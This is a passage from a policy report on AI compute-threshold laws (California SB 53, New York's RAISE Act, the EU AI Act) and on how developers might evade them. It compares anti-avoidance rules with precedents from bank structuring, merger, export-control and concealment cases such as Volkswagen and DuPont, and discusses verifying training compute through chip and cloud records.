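A narrower duty, to report how much compute a method saves but not how it works, would avoid much of this danger and still give an authority the information it needs to revise a threshold. The start-up could report that it had matched a 10^26-operation model with 1.4 × 10^25 operations. If the figure leaked, rivals would still learn that such a saving was possible, and the authority could not verify the figure without seeing more. But rough figures from several companies may be good enough for setting a threshold.

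### Trade secrets, publication and free speech

A method that saves most of the cost of a frontier model is among the most valuable secrets a company can own. Confidential filing, which California already allows for incident reports, would answer part of the objection, but it would not reassure a company that expected the report to reach a foreign government or officials who might later work for a competitor.

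Researchers who publish a method have in effect already reported it, so a duty to report would matter mainly for methods that companies keep secret. Reporting a dangerous method privately does little to contain it if the researcher publishes it the same day, so Scher and colleagues would also ban publishing and teaching prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues' main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. They acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. A similar rule for AI methods would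 also affect far more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

A duty to file a confidential report seems easier to defend in court than a ban, because the researcher can still publish. The authority would learn that the threshold had become outdated, but the duty would not stop anyone from using the method.

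### Would a developer in bad faith report?

A company that hides an efficient method keeps its models below the threshold and prevents competitors from copying the method. It would lose both advantages by reporting, so under a duty that relies on companies to come forward, most reports would come from honest ones. Those reports would still be useful, because if three companies reported large savings in compute, the authority could lower the threshold for everyone, including a fourth that had reported nothing.

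Authorities cannot keep lowering the threshold forever. Each reduction brings more developers under the rules, many of them small, and *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Reports of advances would give authorities earlier notice of that point but would not delay it.

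Scher and colleagues expect legal restrictions to greatly hamper dishonest developers, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also expect intelligence services to notice large secret efforts. They are less confident about a few researchers working on ordinary hardware, and say checking on research is complex and will need continual adjustment.

### What enacted laws have taken up

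None of the EU, California, New York and Illinois laws requires a developer to announce a new training method. The EU comes closest, because its AI Office could learn of one from the technical documentation it can request for smaller models. A company could volunteer information about its compute savings to California's yearly review of definitions, but it is not required to.

Bills go further than statutes in requiring developers to report capabilities. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make developers report dangerous capabilities, but it is still a House bill. California's internal-use summaries might reveal such a capability, but only large frontier developers file them. The start-up with the sevenfold saving has never trained a model above 10^26 operations, so it would file nothing. A legislature would have to extend the duty to companies below the compute threshold to cover the start-up,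 and none of the three states has done that.

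## Good-faith and anti-avoidance rules, and the record of other numerical thresholds

A start-up that stays below 10^26 operations by using a more efficient training method has done nothing wrong. A company that stays below the threshold by splitting one training run among its subsidiaries has defeated the law's purpose, though it may not have broken any rule. Reporting duties treat the two alike because neither has anything to file. To distinguish them, a legislature has to regulate companies' conduct as well as their reporting.

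A good-faith rule can impose three different duties. A duty not to mislead governs what a developer says, an anti-avoidance rule governs how it arranges its work, and a duty of candid cooperation governs how it responds to an authority's questions. A company that splits its training run, announces the split and answers every question truthfully would breach only the anti-avoidance rule.

### False statements and the good-faith exception

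The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, bans frontier developers from saying anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban is not limited to official filings, so it could cover a blog post or an interview.

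The ban does not apply to a developer's statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and this turns out to be false. If managers had seen test results that contradicted the claim, they did not make it in good faith. If they sincerely believed it but had run no tests, the claim was probably unreasonable, and the exception would not protect them. If they had run sound tests that missed the ability, the exception should apply.

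The state therefore does not have to prove that anyone lied. The text does not specify which side has to prove good faith, which could decide a close case. The exception was a late addition, and the California State Assembly lists it among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

New York's original RAISE Act forbade developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents produced under the Act, according to the National Law Review. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's clause and exception instead. This helps the state because a careless falsehood can now be a violation. But the final clause no longer covers omissions, and it applies only to statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, not to everything in a required document. Illinois enacted the same ban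 with a good-faith exception, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

None of the three clauses mentions training compute. If a developer falsely told a newspaper that its model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, a court might not regard that as a statement about catastrophic risk. The link to catastrophic risk would be much clearer if the developer added that the model was therefore too weak to be dangerous.

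Good faith is also no defence to the other violations in SB 53. If a large company forgets to count a stage of training, wrongly concludes that its first big model is just below the threshold, and publishes nothing, it has still failed to publish a required document. The maximum penalty is $1 million, the same as for hiding the stage on purpose. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, which gives a court some room to penalise an honest mistake less, but the Act does not mention motive.

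### Candid answers

The clearest duty to cooperate is in Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to cooperate with the Commission as necessary when it exercises its powers. The duty also applies below 10^25 FLOP, so a provider cannot refuse to discuss its compute count on the ground that the count is low.

The American laws have no general duty of this kind. New York's disclosure statement must name three people who will receive officials' inquiries, but the Act does not require those people to answer fully. California's SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years, and to describe and justify the redaction as far as it can without revealing what it protects. But it does not require developers to keep the chip logs from which an investigator could recalculate training compute.

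### The missing anti-avoidance rule

None of these laws appears to contain a general anti-avoidance rule for its compute threshold. SB 53 and New York's final Act have no such rule, and the Illinois General Assembly's text of the bill that the state Senate passed has none in its operative sections.

SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. That would help the state in a dispute between two plausible readings, such as the one over who trained a model that two affiliates built in stages. It would not let a court disregard the 10^26 threshold to reach a company that stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 on its lawyers' advice.

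The "acting in concert" wording in the New York and Illinois definitions of a person comes closer to an anti-avoidance rule. The state has to show that the group's members worked together, but not that they did so to avoid the law. The wording does not address avoidance by a single company.

Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes a stronger provision that would let regulators "pierce the corporate veil" in cases of bad-faith structuring. Piercing the veil means treating legally separate companies as one, usually so that a parent cannot leave a penalty with a subsidiary that has no assets. The final New York Act repealed the earlier article, and its replacement has no such clause. Even that provision might have settled only who pays for a violation, not whether a split training run crosses the threshold.

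The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions circumvention, but in connection with geography. Recital 22 explains that the Act covers some companies outside the EU so that nobody can escape it by running a system abroad and using the output in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice also has a general doctrine of abuse of rights. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German firm had collected export subsidies on potato products that went to Switzerland and came straight back. The court held that a company can lose a benefit if it met the formal conditions artificially to obtain that benefit and defeated the purpose of the rules. It is unclear whether a judge would extend this doctrine to a compute threshold. The Commission needs it less than an American state would, because it can designate a model below the threshold.

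The fixes that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would change what goes into the count for every developer, regardless of motive, so they are also not anti-avoidance rules in this sense. Four older regimes show how well each approach works when people have money at stake.

### Cash reports at $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer who wants to avoid a report can split a large sum into smaller transactions, a practice called structuring. A Treasury rule addresses the simplest version by requiring banks to add together transactions that they know are for the same person on the same business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report, whatever the reason for the two visits.

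Adding up a customer's transactions does not work when the customer uses several banks, because no single bank sees the total. In 1986 Congress therefore made it an offence to structure transactions to evade the reporting requirement.

Two years later Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a $160,000 gambling debt. Staff told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's check, and they lent him a limousine to visit nearby banks. After learning that banks had to file reports too, he bought a check for less than $10,000 at each of several banks, and a jury convicted him.

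In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only "willful" violations, and the majority held that the government had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and tried to prevent them. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that people may split deposits for reasons unrelated to crime, such as because they fear burglary or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

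Congress responded within nine months by giving structuring its own penalty clause, which left out the word "willfully". So prosecutors now have to prove that a defendant knew of the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was a crime.

Researchers have borrowed the term for AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes "compute structuring", in which a malicious developer divides a training run into smaller workloads and runs them in parallel at different cloud providers. This works best when the parts rarely need to exchange data. The machines that trained the INTELLECT-1 model over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the interval to disguise the pattern of traffic. Cloud providers might spot the traffic between the parts, but this would be difficult unless they shared information. The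 paper describes the likelihood of anyone trying this as uncertain.

The comparison with banks is limited because SB 53 counts all the compute that went into a model, however many cloud companies supplied it. Splitting a deposit can lower the total that legally counts, but splitting a training run among providers only makes the total harder to discover. A developer that did this and then denied being covered would already be evading the existing law. A separate ban on compute structuring would help mainly when investigators could prove that the developer planned to hide the total but could not reconstruct the total itself.

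### The sale of Toshiba Medical

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust authorities and wait before they close the deal. In early 2016 the basic threshold was $78.2 million. The merger rules have included a general anti-avoidance rule (16 CFR 801.90) for decades. If the parties use a transaction or other device to avoid the notification duty, the authorities disregard the device and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

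Canon agreed to buy Toshiba's medical-equipment business in March 2016 for about $6.1 billion. Toshiba, which was recovering from an accounting scandal, needed the money on its books before its financial year ended on March 31, which left no time for a merger review. The duty to notify applies to purchases of voting shares, so Toshiba sold the voting shares to a newly formed company for about $900, while Canon paid the $6.1 billion for a non-voting share and options to acquire the voting shares later. Canon exercised the options in December, after the reviews.

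The US government alleged that the new company's only purpose was to avoid the waiting period. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba settled and paid $2.5 million each. The combined penalty was about 0.08 per cent of the price and came more than three years after Toshiba had received its money. Because the companies settled, no court had to decide how much of an arrangement's purpose must be avoidance before the rule applies. Toshiba's need for cash was a real business reason for a quick sale, but it did not explain selling control of a multibillion-dollar business for $900.

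The European Commission fined Canon €28 million over the same deal without relying on an anti-avoidance rule. It treated the two steps as parts of a single acquisition, because the first step made sense only as preparation for the second. Canon had therefore begun to carry out the acquisition before notifying the Commission and receiving clearance. The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2022. The Commission needed evidence of how the steps fitted together, but not of what the companies had hoped to avoid.

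### User thresholds in the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act places special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain financial tests and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Article 13 forbids companies to split a service, by contractual, technical or any other means, to get under those thresholds. If the Commission suspects a split, it can demand information, and it can still designate the company a gatekeeper despite the split.

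In 2023, Apple disputed how the Commission defined a service when applying the user thresholds, though the dispute did not concern Article 13. Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that its App Store was five stores, which would have left only the iPhone versions with enough users. The Commission compared what the versions did for their users, concluded that Safari was one browser and the App Store one store, and designated both. Apple challenged the App Store finding in court.

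The Commission could rely on a clear definition of what to count, so it did not have to accuse Apple of designing its products around the law. That accusation would have been weak, because Apple had made software for different devices long before the Act existed.

Apple had more success with its operating systems, because the Commission accepted that the tablet system was separate from the iPhone system, which left the tablet system with too few ordinary users to reach the threshold. In April 2024, after an investigation, the Commission designated it anyway. It had eleven times the threshold number of business users, and its number of ordinary users was close to the threshold and likely to rise. A company gains little by staying just under a threshold if the authority can consider other evidence and still designate it. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over models, but the three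 states have no such power.

### Chips just below the limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main limit covered chips that met two conditions. They transferred data to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and they scored at least 4,800 on a measure that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a score of 4,992 (624 × 8).

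Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a transfer rate of 400. Nvidia told Reuters that the new chip met the government's clear test for reduced export control. It later made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, and called it the H800.

Both products were legal. American export rules forbid transactions made with intent to evade them, but the government did not treat the redesigned chips as evasion, since a chip below the limit did not need this kind of licence. Under a purpose test like the merger rule, Nvidia would have had trouble defending the redesign, because its only reason to slow the connections was the limit. The counterargument is that Nvidia complied with a published limit.

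The department rewrote the limits in October 2023, a year after the first version. It dropped the transfer-rate condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also added a measure of processing power per unit of chip area, partly to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into something equally powerful. Exporters had to notify the department 25 days before exporting some chips below the main limit.

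Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, about 1.3 per cent below the new limit of 2,400 for chips of medium density. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would also need a licence, and in July it said it would grant such licences.

These chips show that a fixed numerical limit does little to constrain a capable company that reads it carefully. They also show that some avoidance is partial compliance. The H20 had well under half of the H100's processing power, so the second set of limits lowered the raw power of what Nvidia could sell, even though Nvidia designed chips to fall just within them. The A800 is a better example of avoidance, because Nvidia reduced its connection speed but kept all its processing power.

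### Two affiliates under four tests

Rules modelled on these regimes would differ in how they treat the firm and affiliate that together train one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, each staying below 10^26. Their board may have planned the split to stay outside SB 53. It may have planned both stages for an ordinary reason, such as the affiliate having the customer data for the extra training. Or the affiliate may have decided on its own, a year later, to do the extra training.

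| Test | Model for it | Planned to avoid the law | Planned for ordinary reasons | Affiliate decided alone, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Bank structuring offence | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Purpose | US merger rule | Covered | Not covered, unless the reasons are a pretext | Not covered |
| Effect, for linked steps | European decision on Canon | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
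| Effect, for the total | Adding up a day's deposits | Covered | Covered | Covered |

An intent test depends on what particular people knew and wanted. The version in *Ratzlaf* could not be met in California, because executives cannot know that splitting a training run is illegal when no law forbids it. Under the version Congress later adopted, California would first have to ban splitting, and the attorney general would then need messages, minutes or a witness to show that the executives knew of SB 53's duties and split the run to escape them.

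A purpose test can rely more on the arrangement itself. If the affiliate had no staff, rented its chips from the parent and handed the finished model straight back, an official could infer its purpose without internal emails. The consequence is also milder. Under a rule like the merger rule, the state would ignore the split and treat the group as a frontier developer, with all the normal duties, without anyone having to be convicted of a crime. The test is harder to apply when a board has two motives, for example when it has a good engineering reason for the split but its lawyer also welcomed the regulatory benefit in a note. A legislature would have to specify whether avoidance must be the only purpose, the main one or one of several.

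Tests of effect avoid these questions. California could add the words "together with its affiliates" to the compute part of its definition, as it already does for revenue, and the firm and affiliate would then be over the threshold in all three versions of the story. A start-up that slightly adjusted the same base model would not be, because it is not an affiliate. The group would acquire duties even in the third version, where nobody planned anything, but that seems a modest drawback, since the group does own a model above 10^26 operations.

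But a test of effect covers only the arrangements its drafters thought of. If the law added together the compute of affiliates, a firm could give its base model to a friendly company it does not control, with an understanding about who gets the result. An affiliate rule would not cover that, though New York's "acting in concert" wording might. A legislature could therefore use an effect test in ordinary cases, apply a purpose rule to arrangements that test misses, and consider intent when setting the size of the penalty. Bank law already combines an effect test with penalties that depend on intent.

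### Vagueness, and the case for asking first

Open-ended legal standards make lawful behaviour risky. A developer may train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations to save money and mention SB 53 in an email as a further advantage. Under a broad purpose rule, that email could start an investigation even if the developer's main reason was to save money. Careful companies might respond by training larger models than they need, or by telling engineers never to write about thresholds, which would also deprive honest firms of records that could clear them.

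The best evidence for this worry comes from structuring law. Although the law tested a depositor's purpose, for years the Internal Revenue Service in practice seized bank accounts because of patterns of deposits below $10,000, often without charging anyone. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of these cases in 2017 and found that in about nine out of ten the money came from legal sources. Many of the owners ran small cash businesses. In 2019 Congress limited such seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime.

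SB 53's ban on misleading statements has drawn a milder form of the same objection. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban encourages companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, because a court might later find their statements misleading. The commenter does not claim to know how courts would apply the ban. The good-faith exception answers much of this objection, and large developers must publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments anyway. The incentive to stay silent is stronger for optional remarks, such as a researcher's candid interview.

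Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) notes that a developer that must report an incident within 72 hours may have to file before it understands what happened. The law firm found no safe harbour (a rule that guarantees protection if a company meets set conditions) for early reports that turn out to be wrong. The final Act eases this problem somewhat, because the first report needs only a few basic facts, such as the date and a short description, and the developer may file an amended report later. A reasonable mistake about catastrophic risk would also fall under the good-faith exception. Still, the New York State Senate's text does not explicitly rule out a penalty for a report that is later corrected.

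Safe harbours could also make an anti-avoidance rule more predictable. The law might specify, for example, that a company may always train a smaller model to save money, or that an affiliate's work never counts if it uses less than 1 per cent of the original compute. Companies can design around any such number, as the H20 shows, but a small allowance limits what they can gain by doing so.

An advance ruling is more flexible. The developer describes its plan before starting, and the authority decides whether the law applies. Merger lawyers already get something similar from the Federal Trade Commission's notification staff, who answer questions informally and publish many of the answers. The Commerce Department gives exporters advisory opinions. Two affiliates could describe both training stages, explain why they want to divide the work, and learn whether the law covers them before spending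 tens of millions of dollars.

None of the three states has set up such a procedure in its AI law. California has acknowledged the need for certainty by requiring the yearly review of SB 53's definitions to consider how far a person can tell, before training begins, whether the law will apply. New York may have the easiest way to create a ruling procedure, because its new office could try to do so through its power to adopt rules implementing the Act. The office would need staff who can assess a training plan, and it would have to answer quickly, because reserved chips cost money while they sit idle.

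A ruling protects a company only if the facts it gave were true, so a developer acting in bad faith has little reason to apply for one. But if rulings were quick, confidential and cheap, a company that split a training run near the threshold without applying for one would find it harder to claim later that it had acted in good faith.

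## Cases in which regulated parties hid what they had to report

Advance rulings and rules that add affiliates' compute together work only if companies tell the authority the truth. Iraq, DuPont, Volkswagen and Facebook each withheld or falsified information they owed an authority. Official records and scholarly accounts describe how the truth came out in each case and how long that took.

### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

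Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Under its safeguards agreement, it had to declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let inspectors check it. The inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. The facilities they checked covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by the leader of one of the later inspections.

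Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history of what followed, attributes the failure to detect this work mainly to the safeguards system and less to how the agency applied it. Inspectors mainly checked whether declared material was still where Iraq said it was, which could not reveal material Iraq had never declared.

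In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its entire nuclear weapons program and gave the IAEA the right to inspect suspected sites. Iraq's first declaration denied that it had any weapons-usable material. In May, the first inspection team found buildings stripped of equipment, signs of burned records, and debris scattered after the bombing to cover traces. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the team noticed that the site had needed far more electricity than a transformer factory would.

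Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium. Guards kept the second team out of a military camp for three days, and the equipment was gone when the inspectors got in. The team arrived at another camp without warning. While guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment.

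On July 7 Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. It did not acknowledge research on the weapon itself until October 14, after inspectors had seized documents in Baghdad. The main admissions took six months, even with inspectors in the country and the threat of tougher sanctions. Iraq paid no fine, but the inspectors destroyed its enrichment equipment or made it unusable.

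The older checks had some value. According to a later IAEA paper, Iraq also had a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, which would have been a "readily detectable violation". Iraq was therefore more likely to be caught using declared material than using material the agency did not know about.

The IAEA's governing bodies responded by affirming that the agency had to verify whether declarations were complete as well as correct. According to a training page from PNNL, a US government laboratory, some new measures fell within the agency's existing powers and others needed a new legal instrument. That instrument was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it describe every building on a nuclear site and declare uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear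 material, often at a day's notice.

States choose whether to accept the protocol (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017). By December 2021, 138 states had put it into effect, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A government that plans to hide something can refuse to sign, although its refusal may attract attention.

### DuPont's data on PFOA

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. As with incident reports under the AI laws, the company is the first to judge whether the information qualifies.

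DuPont began using PFOA, a chemical involved in making Teflon, at a West Virginia plant in 1951. In 1981 it obtained blood data showing that PFOA passes from pregnant women to their babies. It moved female employees away from the chemical but did not tell the EPA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. By 1987 it also knew that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline allowed, according to a settlement memorandum posted by the EPA (2013).

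In 1997 the EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, under the terms of a waste permit. DuPont replied within about a month but left out the human blood data. The EPA didn't see that data until March 2001, nearly twenty years after DuPont got it. It came from the lawyer Robert Bilott, who had obtained DuPont's documents in a class action over contaminated drinking water and sent copies to the agency.

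The EPA filed its first complaint in 2004. During settlement talks DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which officials found three more studies that the company should have submitted. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA (2005) called this the largest administrative penalty it had ever obtained. DuPont conceded no facts, and at a hearing it would have argued that the 1981 data only confirmed animal results it had already submitted.

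The law allowed a fine for each day a company failed to report. For the 1981 data alone, the maximum was about $183.8 million (5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at $27,500). The cash penalty for all eight alleged violations was less than 6 per cent of that, partly because of a five-year limitation period. If a judge had allowed fines only for the five years before the complaint, the maximum for the 1981 data would have fallen to $16.6 million. DuPont could also have argued that the EPA was too late to bring the claim at all.

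An earlier compliance programme also weakened the claim about drinking water. In 1991 the EPA had invited companies to settle past failures to report, but its notices and agreements did not make clear what the companies still had to report while the programme ran. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents.

A legislature writing an AI reporting law could avoid both problems. It could start the limitation period when the authority discovers the violation, so that a company gains nothing by hiding a false compute count for longer. If it offered an amnesty for old miscounts, it could state that companies must still file new reports.

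The settlement did not change section 8(e). The EPA wrote that companies had sent in significantly more risk information since its first complaint, though the memorandum gives no figures. In December 2010 the EPA filed another penalty settlement with DuPont over section 8(e) studies (*E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company*, 2010). Those studies may have been old, so the second case is only weak evidence that the record penalty failed to deter.

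### Volkswagen's emissions software

A carmaker needs an EPA certificate for each model it sells in the United States. Its application must describe and justify every device that changes how the emissions controls work under particular conditions, according to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers concluded that they could not build a diesel engine that met new limits on nitrogen oxides and attracted enough buyers. They wrote software that recognised the official test from its published driving pattern. The emissions controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen hid the software from regulators and sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

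*EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that two official checks on cars already in use missed the devices. Manufacturers ran one check themselves, and the EPA ran the other in its own laboratory on only a few dozen vehicles a year. European governments did more testing before sale and also missed the devices.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted heavily on the road. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The study, published in March 2014, found that some of the cars far exceeded the emissions limits on the road. The BMW could meet them, which made it harder to blame the limits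 or diesel engines in general.

The study revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. For the next 18 months, American regulators asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen employees supplied data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator, CARB.

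When Volkswagen pleaded guilty, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that employees had kept deleting files even after the admission. The company paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth more than $15 billion. It also had to accept an independent monitor for at least three years.

American law had long banned such devices, and the EPA had caught manufacturers using them since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973. The agency therefore kept the ban and changed its checks. Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, it warned manufacturers that it might require extra tests to look for hidden software. Under its settlement, Volkswagen had to test cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment used to catch it.

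### Facebook's answers about WhatsApp

The EU's merger rules require companies to give the European Commission correct information, whether or not it affects the outcome of the review. In August 2014 Facebook notified the Commission that it planned to buy WhatsApp. It claimed that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically, and repeated this in September in reply to a question. The Commission approved the purchase in October.

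The Commission learned from Facebook's own plans that the company's answers had been false. In June 2016 Facebook sent it a paper about product improvements that relied on a form of user matching "not widely available in 2014", according to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*. The Commission asked for an explanation four weeks later. In August WhatsApp announced that it might link its users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission concluded that such matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this.

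In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about the WhatsApp takeover (*Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). The case took less than ten months from the first request for an explanation. Facebook's cooperation helped keep it short, as did the legal standard, which required the Commission to show only negligence and not an intent to deceive. Facebook admitted negligence. The EU AI Act's fines for misleading answers also cover negligence.

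The approval stood because the Commission had also considered in 2014 what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had found no harm to competition. The European consumer organisation BEUC regretted in *Facebook/WhatsApp merger* (2017) that the Commission did not reopen the merger decision. Facebook kept WhatsApp, so the fine was its only penalty for the false answers.

A 2004 EU reform raised the maximum fine for misleading information in merger reviews from €50,000 to 1 per cent of a company's turnover, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). The Facebook decision was the first under the new ceiling.

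### How the four concealments came out

| Party | What it hid | What exposed it | How long that took | Sanction | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium, enrichment plants and weapons research | Special inspections, guided by intelligence | Years, then six months of inspections | Loss of the equipment | Additional Protocol (1997) |
| DuPont | Health data and water contamination | Documents from a class action | Nearly 20 years for the oldest data | $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million in projects | None in the settlement |
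| Volkswagen | Software that recognised emissions tests | Independent road tests, then regulators' questions | About 9 years from plan to admission | $4.3 billion, plus earlier settlements | Extra tests for hidden software |
| Facebook | Its ability to match user accounts | Its own later product plans | Just under 2 years | €110 million | None; the ceiling rose in 2004 |

Routine reporting and checks exposed none of these concealments. People noticed that the electricity supply at Tarmiya in Iraq and the exhaust of Volkswagen cars on ordinary roads did not fit the official accounts. To explain these discrepancies, investigators still needed captured equipment and documents in Iraq and an admission from Volkswagen.

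The official accounts do not credit an employee with first exposing any of the four cases, although people inside Iraq's programme may have supplied some of the intelligence. Employees certainly knew about the concealment, though. According to the American charges, Volkswagen engineers explained the software to two senior managers in 2012, and the managers encouraged them to keep hiding it. An engineer with a safe way to report outside the company could have exposed the scheme then, more than a year before the road-test study came out.

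Facebook had also told the Commission in writing that it could not match accounts, which gave officials a specific claim to compare with what it did later. DuPont had mostly stayed silent, which let it argue about whether the data was important enough to report. A Californian AI developer that denies being covered is in DuPont's position, because it has given the state no compute figure that later evidence could contradict. If California required developers to file a figure, officials could catch a false one by comparing it with what the developer told investors about the size of a training run.

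These cases cannot show how often each kind of check works, because they include only concealment that was discovered. They over-represent cases in which what was hidden left a building, polluted water or affected products on sale. They probably also understate how long concealment lasts, since the table omits any company that has hidden something for thirty years and is still hiding it. A false compute count has no obvious victim, so it may resemble the undiscovered cases more than the known ones.

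### Chips, power and cloud records as a second source

A large training run does leave physical traces. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, argues that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs chips and buildings that outsiders can detect and count. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The brief adds that developers' own reports do not replace outside checks.

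Records of chip sales could help an authority work out where to look, which the IAEA failed to do before 1991. About 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. The authority could list every company that owns at least, say, 10,000 such chips and ask each one to report its largest training run, even if it had filed nothing. The list would need regular revision, because newer chips are faster and a company can run fewer chips for longer.

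Sales records would miss companies that rent their chips, but cloud suppliers keep records of those customers. The Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify a government before a large run, and cloud suppliers check the notice before providing the computing power. Banks already check their customers' identities in a similar way. The scheme would suit start-ups that rent, which have the most to gain from staying below a threshold they have never crossed. It would do little about a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres and would be checking itself. The board also warns that developers can rent capacity in another country.

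Electricity use is a weaker clue for AI than it was at Tarmiya. A transformer factory does not need that much power, so the load contradicted Iraq's story. A data centre uses a lot of power whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Tamper-resistant meters could record energy use and traffic between chips, but the board notes that they could not show what the chips were computing.

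More advanced hardware might verify the computation itself without exposing a company's secrets. Experts disagree widely about whether rival states could rely on it. Optimistic estimates collected by the board say this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimistic ones say it is impossible. A state that only wants to check companies on its own territory has an easier task, since it can also demand records and question staff.

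AI developers can also get rid of evidence more easily than Iraq could. Iraq tried to blow up some of its magnets, but the metal was too thick even for modern explosives. A developer can copy a finished model to another country and delete the training logs within hours. Volkswagen faced a separate criminal charge of obstruction for destroying documents. A duty to keep chip logs for several years would similarly let a state penalise a developer for missing records, even when the state could not reconstruct the compute count. SB 53 has no such duty.

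No AI authority has inspectors with the access that the IAEA had in Iraq, though draft AI treaties propose inspections. The EU's AI Office can ask for access to a model, but that would not settle a dispute about training compute. An evaluator can count the model's parameters, but training compute also depends on how much text the developer trained it on, which the finished model does not record.

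Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^25 operations when the true figure is 1.3 × 10^26, but the authority obtains its cloud bill. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the reported run would need about 63 million H100 chip-hours, and the bill shows 91 million. The authority then has two figures that differ by 28 million chip-hours, much as American regulators had two different sets of emissions figures in 2014.

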